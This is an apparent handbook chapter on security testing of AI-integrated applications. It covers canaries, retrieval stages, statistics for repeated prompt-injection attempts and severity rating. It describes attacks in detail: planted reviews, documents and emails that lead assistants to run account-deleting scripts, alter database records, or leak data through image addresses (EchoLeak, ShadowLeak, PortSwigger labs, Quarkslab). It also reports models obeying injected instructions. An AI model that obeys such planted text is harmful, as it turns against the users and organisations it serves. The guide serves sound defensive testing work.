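The record should show what declined the request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. When a classifier intervenes, the API returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". When the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error. When the model declines, the refusal is ordinary text. A test program that counts only errors will miss both the classifier's refusals and the model's. Owners can set Microsoft's optional detectors to report without blocking, so the tester should save both whether the filter detected something and whether it blocked it.

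The provider's original response is worth keeping because tools may relabel it. An evaluation tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, records a classifier's refusal under the stop reason "content_filter" and also saves the category and explanation. Anthropic warns that the explanation's wording can change, so the category is better for counting refusals, although some have no category.

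A classifier can also stop a reply after the model has written part of it. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but a page that displays text as it arrives may already have shown it. The tester should search the partial output for the canary and check the live page before recording that nothing got through.

Starting a new conversation for each attempt matters even more here. Anthropic warns that after a classifier intervenes, the conversation will keep producing refusals unless the application removes or rewrites the message that triggered the classifier.

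The tester also needs to know which model answered. With automatic switching, the response includes the model's name, and the usage data lists the attempts. In a streamed reply, the second model can continue from the first one's partial text, so a single reply may contain text from both. For about an hour after a switch, requests in that conversation can go straight to the second model. These replies lack the usual marker of a switch, so a tester who looks only for the marker could attribute the results to the wrong model.

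The account used for testing can also affect the results. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved security professionals get classifiers that block less, because the normal ones may interrupt work such as validating exploits. A tester with such an account may see fewer refusals than the helpdesk's customers would, so trials meant to measure the application's resistance should use the application's own account and settings. An outside firm that wants to use its special access on a client's systems needs separate approval from Anthropic.

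Here is an invented record for one attempt on the helpdesk:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Full ticket text and canary; new conversation; attempt 3 of 20 |
| Raw reply | Empty, with no partial text and no tool call |
| What declined | Classifier; stop reason "refusal", category "cyber" |
| Model | Claude Fable 5 requested; no other model answered |
| Setup | Date, application's account, system prompt version, filter settings |
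| Staff page | Not tested by this attempt |
| Same string returned by a stub | Letters turned bold |

The test with the stub already showed that the page interprets HTML from the model, so the tester doesn't need to find wording that gets past the refusal. The tester should count the refusal with the other 19 attempts, because it is evidence of how often the model writes this string.

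## How does text planted in a document reach a sink later?

In the tests so far, the assistant read each ticket soon after the tester submitted it. In second-order delivery, the text stays in a document until someone else asks a question that retrieves it, so the application can lose or change a canary at many more points before it reaches the staff page.

Suppose the helpdesk adds a search box to the staff page. Customers can attach documents to their tickets. When an employee asks a question, the application finds relevant passages in old tickets and attachments and gives them to the assistant along with the question. This design is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The page saves each answer as a suggested fix, which other employees see when they open a similar ticket. A stub has already shown that the page interprets HTML in the model's output.

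### The stages between upload and page

| Stage | What can lose or change the text | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The form rejects the file, or the program that extracts its text drops tags, comments or footnotes | The stored file and the extracted text |
| Chunking | A cut separates the canary from the sentences around it | The list of chunks |
| Indexing | The indexing job hasn't run yet, fails on the file or skips it as a duplicate | The document's entries in the index |
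| Retrieval | Other passages match the question better, or the employee lacks permission to see this one | The retrieval log |
| Context | The application shortens the passages, or a filter removes one | The full prompt sent to the model |
| Emission | The model leaves out, rewords or refuses to write the canary | The raw output |
| Second storage | The application cleans or shortens the answer, or doesn't save it | The saved answer |
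| Interpretation | The page displays the tags as text | The page in a browser |

Whether an outsider can complete the first stage depends on permissions. According to Vulners' *EUVD-2026-13210*, a missing check in SQLBot, a tool that answers questions about company data, let any logged-in user upload terminology containing planted instructions. The tester should therefore upload the document from the least privileged account in scope. The canary's tags should be visible characters in a plain text file, because a program that extracts text from a web page normally treats real tags as formatting and removes them.

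Applications rarely give a model whole documents. They cut each document into chunks and retrieve only a few, so a cut can split the planted text. If the chunks are N characters long and don't overlap, a string of L characters at a random position has a chance of (L − 1)/N of falling across a cut. For an 18-character canary and 1,000-character chunks, that is 1.7 per cent. But the canary also needs some text around it that makes the assistant likely to quote it. If the whole passage has 300 characters, the chance of a cut inside it is about 30 per cent.

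Many applications avoid this by making neighbouring chunks overlap. If each chunk repeats the last O characters of the one before, every passage of up to O + 1 characters is complete in at least one chunk. An overlap of 300 characters would keep this passage whole.

The application usually indexes a chunk by running it through an *embedding model*, which turns text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The application turns the employee's question into a list in the same way and retrieves the chunks that match it best, perhaps the top five. A common measure of the match between lists a and b is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

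A planted chunk is ranked against every other chunk in the index. If it ranks sixth and the application retrieves five, the model never receives it. A test system with a dozen documents will retrieve a planted one far more often than a live system with 100,000, so the tester should fill the test system with a realistic number of invented documents.

The canary can also affect the ranking. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) reports that randomly changing a text's characters reduced its similarity to the original to as little as 0.7 in an OpenAI embedding model. The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored higher than that. One short canary in a long passage will probably have a much smaller effect, but a passage full of random strings may never match an ordinary question.

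### Why 27 per cent of markers arrive

Suppose that the document gets into the index in 90 per cent of trials. When it does, the employee's question retrieves the right chunk 50 per cent of the time. When the model receives that chunk, it emits the canary 60 per cent of the time. The canary then reaches the raw output in

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27,

or 27 per cent of trials. On average, 100 trials would go like this:

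| Stage | Trials that get this far | Trials lost here |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | 100 | – |
| In the index | 90 | 10 |
| Retrieved | 45 | 45 |
| Emitted | 27 | 18 |

The model contributed to only 18 of the 73 failures. A tester who looked only at the answers might conclude that the model leaves out or refuses the canary 73 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent. The largest loss is at retrieval, and an attacker could reduce it by planting text that matches more questions. If every question retrieved the right chunk, the canary would arrive in 54 per cent of trials with no change in the model's behaviour.

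Each rate assumes that the previous stage succeeded, so the tester has to measure emission using passages that the application retrieved. Pasting a passage into a chat would not measure the same rate, because in the search feature the model also receives four other passages and an employee's question.

The rates are also averages over different documents and questions. A search index usually returns the same chunks for the same question, so asking one question ten times gives ten tests of whether the model emits the planted text, but roughly one test of whether the index retrieves it.

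### Finding the loss with identifiers

The tester can find where a canary disappeared by giving each document its own identifiers, a different one for each stage. This set belongs to one document, a short guide to an invented printer called the Larkfield 300. Each string begins differently to avoid copying errors.

| Identifier | Where the tester puts it | What finding it means |
|---|---|---|
| `fn6w3qzk` | In the file name | If the document list contains it, the application stored the file |
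| `tx9k4mbe` | In the first paragraph | If the index contains it, the application extracted and indexed the beginning |
| `rv7c2hjd` | In a later passage, as the paper tray's part number | If the prompt contains it, the application retrieved that passage |
| `nc4<b>gtv</b>8yp5` | In the same passage, as the reference to quote when ordering | If the raw output contains it, the model emitted the canary |
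| `aj5u7swx` | In the employee's question | If a log entry contains it, the entry belongs to this request |

The tester logs in as a test employee and asks for the tray's part number and the ordering reference. If the index contains both `tx9k4mbe` and `rv7c2hjd` but the prompt contains neither, the passage was lost during retrieval or prompt assembly, and the tester can tell which from the retrieval log. If the prompt contains the whole passage but the answer gives only the part number, the model left out the canary. If letters appear in bold on the page, the canary survived every stage.

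Outside testers often can't see the index or the prompt. But if the model correctly gives the tray's part number as `rv7c2hjd`, they can conclude that the passage reached the model, because it has no other source for that number. If the answer is wrong, any earlier stage could have failed.

As a control, the tester can use an employee's account to upload a second guide, for a different invented printer and with its own identifiers. If the application repeatedly retrieves the employee's guide but never the customer's, it may be handling customers' documents differently, which could be a deliberate and useful protection.

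PortSwigger's *Lab* on indirect prompt injection uses a false fact in a similar way. The tester posts a review saying that an umbrella is out of stock, and the shop's chat assistant then tells people the same thing. This confirms that reviews can influence the assistant's answers, and the tester deletes the review before trying anything harmful.

### A product review that runs script in someone else's chat

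In PortSwigger's *Lab* on insecure output handling, the sink is a browser. The practice shop has a page of product reviews and a chat assistant that can look up a product. The review page encodes text correctly, so a script in a review doesn't run there. The chat window doesn't encode its replies, so the script can run if the assistant repeats the review. A tester who checked only the review page would have missed the flaw.

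In the exercise, the tester first sends a harmless script through the chat, and it runs and opens an alert box. The tester then puts the same script in a review of a product that the intended victim isn't interested in, and asks the assistant about that product. The model warns that a review contains potentially harmful code, but the alert box opens again, presumably because the reply included the code.

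The next review contains only a script that deletes the reader's account. The assistant replies with an error, and the tester's account is not deleted. PortSwigger infers that the model identified the script and ignored it, but without the raw output, a technical fault could look the same. When the tester puts the script inside an ordinary-sounding review, the model repeats it and the tester's account is deleted. The tester then posts that review on a leather jacket that a simulated customer, Carlos, often asks about. When Carlos asks the assistant about the jacket, the script deletes his account.

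This application looks up the product by name or number instead of searching by similarity, so retrieval is much more reliable than in the helpdesk example. The main uncertainty is whether the model will emit the planted text. PortSwigger warns that the exercise uses a live model, so people may have to reword their text. Because PortSwigger built the shop to be vulnerable, the exercise demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common the flaw is.

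### Planted records that change a database

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, also tested an indirect version of the database attack described earlier. They built a job board where anyone could post a vacancy and a chatbot answered questions by querying the database. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 at temperature zero. They ran each attack 20 times on two versions of the chatbot, a *chain* that could run one query per question and an *agent* that could run several.

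In one attack, a planted job description contained the false claim that there were no vacancies. When another user asked about jobs, the chain repeated the claim in every run and the agent repeated it in 60 per cent of runs. In its other runs, the agent either left out the planted vacancy or listed it with the others.

The other attack worked in every run with the agent. When a user asked an ordinary question about vacancies, the agent retrieved the planted description and changed another user's email address in the database before answering. An attacker who controlled the new address might be able to reset that user's password and take over the account.

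The model wrote the SQL itself, so this attack didn't depend on the model copying planted text exactly. A tester who searched the answer for a copied string would have found nothing, even though the database had changed. To test this sink harmlessly, a tester can plant a request for a query that only returns a random identifier, then look for that query in the database log.

The researchers tried seven models. Five were reliable enough to run the agent, and the email attack changed the address with all five. The attack was less clean with PaLM 2 and Llama 2, where the model either revealed the change in its answer or repeated the update endlessly without answering. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, had failed to reproduce this attack on GPT-4. The later success could be due to better prompts or the newer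 version of LangChain, but either way the first failure had not shown that GPT-4 was safe.

Two hired security analysts then attacked five real open-source applications. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. The team ran local copies in isolated containers because testing applications deployed online raised ethical concerns. The analysts manipulated answers in all nine combinations of application and model. The multi-step attack was possible in six combinations and succeeded in five.

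In the other two applications, the code prevented the multi-step attack. One blocked every query that would change data, and the other ran exactly one query per question. Neither restriction depended on how the model responded to planted text. Some applications also limited the number of characters in query results, which made the attack harder because the limit could cut the planted text short. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later article for practitioners, calls the stronger resistance of models such as GPT-4 "incidental rather than a dependable mitigation".

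The team also trained a model to generate attacks automatically, with up to 40 prompts for each attack. The model succeeded in six of the eight direct attacks on the real applications, but in only five of the 15 indirect ones, compared with 14 for the analysts. An automated scan that finds no second-order path is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The models in these tests are now old, and similar techniques failed when Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried them on newer models in April 2026. But they gave no separate count of the failed attempts, and their assistant had no SQL tool, so their tests don't show how newer models would behave in the job-board experiment. *Words Become SQL* says public reports of anyone destroying a customer database this way are still rare.

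### EchoLeak: from an email to an image request

EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. In Ravia's account, the attack had four steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email, which became part of the material that Copilot searched.
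2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, and Copilot retrieved part of the email.
3. Instructions in the email led the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the address of an image.
4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link or do anything except use Copilot normally. But the employee had to ask a question that retrieved the email, so the attacker couldn't choose when the attack would happen.

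To make Copilot more likely to retrieve their email, the Aim Labs researchers wrote a long one with sections on many workplace topics. Ravia explains that an email about one topic would match only a narrow range of questions. The researchers expected Copilot to split the long email into chunks that would match different questions. Copilot did retrieve it for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't give a success rate, and the team didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally.

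Microsoft had protections at several stages, but each had a gap. A classifier that looks for injected instructions did not flag the email, because it read like a message to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some Markdown syntax for links and images. The page's content security policy allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request.

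If a content security policy blocks an image request to the tester's own host, an approved service may still forward the request there. The tester can go through the list of approved domains with the owner and ask whether any of them forwards requests.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both recorded that an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but the evidence comes from a demonstration by researchers.

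*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The assistant made the request from OpenAI's servers, so a tester who monitored only the victim's browser and company computers might miss it, but a log on the receiving host would show it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

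### When the answer goes back into storage

A 2026 flaw in AnythingLLM, an application for asking questions about shared documents, shows the effect of the second storage stage. According to *CVE-2026-41318*, a record from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, the application sanitised the model's Markdown everywhere except in chart captions. Instructions planted in a shared document could influence the text the model wrote around a chart. The application saved that text in the chat history, and any script in it ran in the browser of every other user who opened the conversation.

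The record lists the flaw's severity as 5.4, and version 1.12.1 fixes it. A tester who put a canary only in an ordinary answer would have missed the flaw, because the application cleaned ordinary answers correctly. Finding it required asking a question that produced a chart. It is therefore worth listing every kind of output the assistant can create and testing each with its own identifier.

Sometimes the planted text reaches the browser without the model writing it. Open WebUI, a program for running a private chat assistant, could display a document's contents as HTML when a reader previewed a citation. *CVE-2026-26192* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, explains that someone first had to alter the chat history by hand, and that a script in the document also ran when a reader opened the citation in a shared chat. The developers fixed this in version 0.7.0, and their advisory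 is linked from the record at NVD, the US database. On the helpdesk's staff page, the tester should open the sources under each answer as well as the answer itself.

### Planting text safely and removing it

In PortSwigger's practice shop, the tester could safely try the account-deleting review on a product that Carlos didn't ask about, but in a real shop any customer might ask about it. A tester should therefore work in a *test tenant*, a separate area of the system with its own users, documents and index, and should plant only inert text there.

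The facts in the text should be harmless too. If a tester wrote that a real printer was out of stock, an employee might repeat it to a customer. Writing about an invented printer avoids this. The tester can also put a contact name in the file's properties, so an employee who finds the guide knows who to ask.

If the owner wants to know how often the live index retrieves a planted document, the agreed scope should explicitly include that test, and the tester can plant a plain identifier with no tags. The tester can then use the test tenant to check separately what the page does with markup.

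Before uploading anything, the tester starts an inventory of every document and every place where copies may appear. For the Larkfield guide, it might look like this:

| Place | What may remain | How to check that it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket attachment | The original file | Search the file store for `fn6w3qzk` |
| Search index | Chunks and their embeddings | Look up the document's number, and search the stored text for `tx9k4mbe` and `rv7c2hjd` |
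| Answer cache | A saved reply to the test question | Ask the question again and check the log for a fresh search |
| Suggested fixes and chat histories | Answers containing the canary or the part number | Search for the part number and for the canary with and without its tags |
| Assistant's memory | Notes that carry over to later conversations | List the notes, then ask about the printer in a new conversation |
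| Backups | Copies of all of these | Record when the last affected backup expires |

Deleting the original file may leave its chunks in the index, where the assistant can still find them. Deleting only the chunks may also fail, because the next indexing run can recreate them from the file. The safest order is to delete the file, then the chunks, then the saved answers and memories. The tester repeats the checks after the next indexing run.

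An exact search of the stored text, or a lookup by document number, is a more reliable way to confirm that the chunks are gone than a similarity search. A similarity search works poorly here because it returns whatever is closest in meaning, and a random identifier has hardly any meaning to match. Paraphrases need a separate search because they may not contain an identifier. For example, an assistant might have saved a note that "the Larkfield 300 needs a special tray", which only a search for the printer's invented name would find.

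Memories are easy to overlook because they can cause harm long after the test. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a hypothetical attack in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser write a false payment address into an assistant's memory. The user sees nothing at the time, but days later they ask for payment details in an unrelated conversation, and the assistant supplies the false address. A tester's canary can also persist in memory, so the clean-up has to include the memories of the account that uploaded the document and of every test account that asked about it.

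The tester keeps the logs that support the finding in a place the assistant can't search. If the owner later restores a backup from the test period, the planted documents may return, and someone will need the inventory to remove them again.

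## How many attempts make a negative result meaningful?

If the canary is missing from the model's raw output after one attempt, it may still appear when the tester submits the same ticket again, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, contrasts this with SQL injection, where the database treats the same input the same way every time. In his example, a model did not follow an injected instruction at first but followed it when he sent the same input again. He advises testers to repeat each test string and then check any apparent success, because a model can produce a convincing but false result, such as a made-up list of hidden instructions.

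### From one attempt to many

Call p the chance that the model emits the canary in one attempt. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, (1 − p)^k must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

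If p is 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 attempts. If p is 27 per cent, as in the planted-document example, ten are enough. If p is 1 per cent, it takes 299.

### What a run of failures rules out

A tester normally doesn't know p and wants to know which values are still plausible after n failures. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce n failures in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains, U, satisfies (1 − U)^n = 0.05, so

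U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, U is close to 3/n when n is large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors faced the same problem when a complication had not yet occurred in a small trial.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest rate still allowed | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
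| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the chance that p is below the bound in this test. The true rate could be zero, but no number of failed attempts can prove it.

### A published zero out of ten

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran every attack ten times against GPT-5.2 and ten times against Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. If the trials were independent, the true success rate of each attack could still be as high as about 26 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tried three times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

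Ten failures are still useful evidence against a high rate. If p is 1 per cent, they are 21 times as likely as if it is 27 per cent, but only 1.5 times as likely as if it is 5 per cent. The test can therefore separate a model that often complies from one that rarely does, but not two that both rarely comply.

Combining the four direct attacks gives 0 out of 40 for each of these models and lowers the bound to 7.2 per cent, but that bound applies to the average rate across the four attacks. An average can hide large differences between attacks: Gemini changed data in every trial of one attack and never succeeded in another.

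All these figures assume that the trials are independent, but the ten trials for each attack shared one conversation. If the first reply determined the other nine, the ten trials count as only one, and the bound is 95 per cent.

### When attempts are not independent

Kaur gives a standard correction for trials that come in groups. Suppose each conversation contains m trials, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Then n trials provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Sixty trials in six conversations of ten are equivalent to about 32 independent trials if ρ is 0.1, and to only six if ρ is 1.

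When every trial fails, the results don't vary, so the tester can't estimate ρ from them. The tester can instead count each conversation as one trial. If six conversations of ten attempts each contain no success, the chance that such a conversation contains one could still be as high as 39 per cent. Starting a new conversation for each attempt avoids the problem and takes little extra work.

Separate attempts can be close to independent. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) report a clustering measure of 1.24 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, where 1 would indicate independence. For the most effective kind of wording, they calculate that resending one prompt ten times would succeed at least once 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent if attempts were independent.

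Caching can be a more serious problem. If an application returns a saved reply when it receives the same request, 59 requests may test the model only once. A new canary in each ticket normally prevents this, and testers can check the provider's usage log to see whether the model ran each time. Repeating an identical request at temperature zero also adds little, so the tickets themselves have to vary.

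The provider may also change the system during a test. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a project in which a component that wrote prompts for authorised tests began refusing work it had done a week earlier, after the provider changed its safety classifier but with no change to the project's code. The paper recommends requesting a dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. The provider may still update its classifier separately, so a tester can send the same few control requests at the start and end of the test. If their results differ noticeably, the trials may have measured two different systems.

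### One wording or many?

Sending one ticket 59 times measures how often that wording works, while sending 59 different wordings once each measures the average success rate of wordings like those. Suppose one wording in 50 always works and the others never do. A tester who picks one wording at random has a 98 per cent chance of seeing no successes, however many times they send it, compared with 30 per cent for a tester who sends 59 random wordings once each.

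Aljumaily and colleagues made only 24 attempts with each kind of injected instruction, but that was enough to show a real gap between two of them. With no defence in place, Qwen2.5-1.5B obeyed one kind in 50 per cent of attempts and the other, which claimed to be an urgent system notice, in 4 per cent.

Such differences also explain why published results for repeated attacks fall below the formula's predictions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports a test of five hijacking tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. News reports give figures for later Claude models: The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat on Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

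| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

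The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The formula's predictions are too high in every row because the rate for one attempt is an average across attacks. Some attacks succeed often, so repeating them soon adds nothing, while others keep failing. If half of a set of attacks have a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt and the rest have none, the average is 5 per cent. The formula then predicts that 95 per cent of the attacks will succeed within 59 attempts each, but at most 50 per cent can.

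A determined attacker will also learn from failures. NIST's team, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to get hostile emails past an assistant's defences, teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 to 506 submissions first, depending on the type of detector. A bound calculated from fixed wordings doesn't cover attackers who adapt in this way. Kaur counts an expert's whole series of adaptive prompts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the results of the ones before it.

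### Chance in the model, not in the page

These calculations apply only to p, the chance of emission. A tester can check the sink with a stub, without repeated trials.

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested deterministic components separately, which required no sampling. They took several programs that approve or block a model's tool calls and checked which of 33 harmful calls each would allow. A simple check of the calls' arguments would have allowed 18, a hardened version six, and a program that limited each task to the permissions it needed only one.

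They then connected Qwen2.5-7B to the strictest program. The model proposed the attacker's call in 84 per cent of attacks, but only 7.7 per cent achieved the attacker's goal. The successful attacks were all in one of the 13 tasks. The researchers calculate that ten attempts would leave the figure at about 8 per cent, because repetition gives the model more chances to comply but doesn't change what the program permits.

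### When to stop

For the helpdesk, a tester could use this procedure:

1. Test the staff page with a stub. If it displays every relevant kind of markup as text, more trials with the model can't reveal a flaw in that page.
2. Agree with the owner on the highest emission rate that the test must rule out, and calculate n from it.
3. Write down n, the wordings, the settings and what counts as a success before starting.
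4. Check that the test can detect a success by sending a ticket with a plain identifier that the assistant normally repeats.
5. Send each ticket in a new conversation with a new canary, and replace any attempt that ends in a technical fault.
6. Stop at the first confirmed emission or after n valid attempts.

The owner can base the acceptable rate on how often an attacker can try. If an attacker gets m attempts and the owner accepts a chance r that at least one succeeds, the test needs

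n ≥ m × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

If the helpdesk blocks an account after 20 suspicious tickets and the owner accepts a 10 per cent chance that one of them succeeds, the tester needs 569 attempts without a success. This assumes that the attacker uses the tested wording and can't open another account. Selvi advises agreeing in advance on how many requests the tester may make. If the limit is 20 requests, the tester can still run the test, but the report should give the bound for 20 attempts.

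Stopping at the first success doesn't weaken a negative result, because a run without a success always includes all n attempts. However, dismissing a success as a glitch and starting again does weaken it. If the true success rate is 5 per cent, a run of 59 attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of producing no successes, but a tester who makes five such runs has a 22 per cent chance of getting at least one with no successes to report. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper about detecting machine-written text, likewise fixes the number of trials in advance and requires a sequential method if the results determine when to stop.

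*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes using the *sequential probability ratio test* for automated security testing. The test compares two hypotheses after every attempt and stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. If the hypotheses are emission rates of 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent, each failure slightly lowers the odds of the higher rate, and each success multiplies them by ten. It takes 65 failures in a row to reduce the odds by a factor of 20, so the method saves no effort when every attempt fails. It is more useful when an occasional success is acceptable and the owner wants to know which rate is closer to the truth.

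Spikee can retry a prompt until it succeeds or reaches a limit, but Reversec Labs sets the default limit to one attempt. A tester who raises it should also save the number of attempts, since a success on the third try doesn't mean that the success rate is one in three.

More attempts also give a faulty detector more chances to report a false success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. A detector that counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success reported at least one success for every request. A model that judged the content of the replies reported successes for only half of the requests. An exact search for the canary in the raw output largely avoids this problem.

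A detector that misses some emissions makes a clean result look stronger than it is. If it finds only 80 per cent of emissions, 59 clean attempts rule out rates above 6.2 per cent instead of 4.95 per cent. Kaur recommends measuring the detection rate of the whole test procedure on a model known to produce the output, and notes that laboratories almost never report this rate.

### Writing down a negative finding

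"Not vulnerable" claims more than any number of failed attempts can support. An invented finding for the helpdesk could read:

> On 5 and 6 October 2026, the testers sent 59 tickets to the helpdesk's test system, each with a new canary in a new conversation. The assistant used Claude Fable 5 (exact version in appendix 1) with the live application's temperature, system prompt and filters. Every ticket used wording A from appendix 2. No raw output contained the canary with its tags. The model refused six requests and left the canary out of 53 summaries. Two further attempts timed out, and the testers replaced them. If the attempts were independent, the result rules out an emission rate above 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only for this wording, model and setup. A stub test showed that the staff page interprets HTML from the model, and that finding remains open.

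If the testers had used several wordings, the finding would need to give the number of attempts for each, because one wording could work even if the bound on the average is low. The testers replaced attempts that timed out because nobody knows what the model would have written. If eight of the 59 attempts had timed out and not been replaced, only 51 would count, and the bound would rise to 5.7 per cent. Refusals do count towards the total.

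A negative result should be reported with the settings of the test, because it can be weak evidence about other settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, 57.1 per cent of attacks on the same model had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

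The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these are treated as independent trials, the average success rate for scenarios of that kind could still be as high as 2.3 per cent. In the broader test summarised above, attackers occasionally succeeded against the same model.

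## What does a confirmed path prove, and how is it repaired?

When a customer's canary appears in bold on the helpdesk's staff page, the tester has proved that an outsider can make an employee's browser interpret HTML. The owner then needs to know how much harm this path could do and which part of the application to change.

### How severity depends on the reader

Severity depends mostly on whose session or privileges the sink uses, who can write to the source, and what the victim has to do. For example, Microsoft's severity scale for online services rates cross-site scripting Low if victims have to enter the malicious code themselves, Important if the script can take session tokens, and Critical if it can do so without any action by the victim.

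Microsoft rates prompt injection in much the same way on its separate scale for AI systems. An attack that takes another user's data or uses their privileges is Critical if it requires no action from the user and Important if the user has to click something. Microsoft doesn't count getting a model to reveal its system prompt as a vulnerability.

Suppose the helpdesk displayed the same markup in three places, and that each would run a script as readily as it shows bold type:

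| Where the markup appears | Whose session it runs in | What the victim has to do | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own chat | The customer's | Type in the attack | Low |
| A chat transcript with a shareable link | Anyone's who opens it | Click the link | Important |
| The summary on the staff page | An employee's | Read tickets as usual | Critical |

The last rating assumes that ordinary work doesn't count as an action by the victim. Microsoft seems to take that view, because it recorded EchoLeak as needing no user action, although an employee had to ask Copilot a question.

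When the sink is on a server, the access that the server or its account has takes the place of the reader's session. In its examples for server-side request forgery, Microsoft rates a flaw Low if it only lets an outsider scan ports, and Important if it leaks sensitive information from an internal service. TicketOracle's web tool could do both, so a tester who stopped after the port probe would have underrated the flaw.

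### How Quarkslab's testers took over an administrator's account

In 2026, the security company Quarkslab described a security test in which its testers started with a low-privileged account and gained control of a customer's whole platform. They attacked the live system, but the published write-up demonstrates the flaws in a rebuilt version, a fictional medical assistant called FailMed AI. The rebuilt version used a custom model because the original was no longer available.

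The testers first used Spikee to send a ready-made set of prompts, and the application let them send a great many. The chat page displayed a Markdown image they had asked for. An attacker could have used this to steal medical data by having the model put a summary of the data into the image's address. But a patient would first have had to enter the attacker's prompt, so the testers looked for something more serious.

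The testers asked an ordinary question about their health and told the model to end its answer with HTML containing a script. The model complied, the page inserted the reply as HTML, and the script ran, although at this stage the testers could attack only themselves.

The application stored each user's login token in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with its requests. A site can hide a cookie from scripts by marking it HttpOnly, but this site had not done so. The testers' script could therefore read their own token, which gave them no access they didn't already have.

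They still needed a way to run the script in someone else's browser. The chat page had no share button, but every conversation had a predictable address, and the server returned the conversation to any logged-in user without checking who owned it. An attacker could leave the script in a conversation and send the address to a doctor or an administrator. When the victim opened it, the script would run in the victim's session and send the token to the attacker, who could then log in as the victim and, if the victim was an administrator, take over the platform.

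| Flaw | What it was worth alone | Repair | What the repair would stop |
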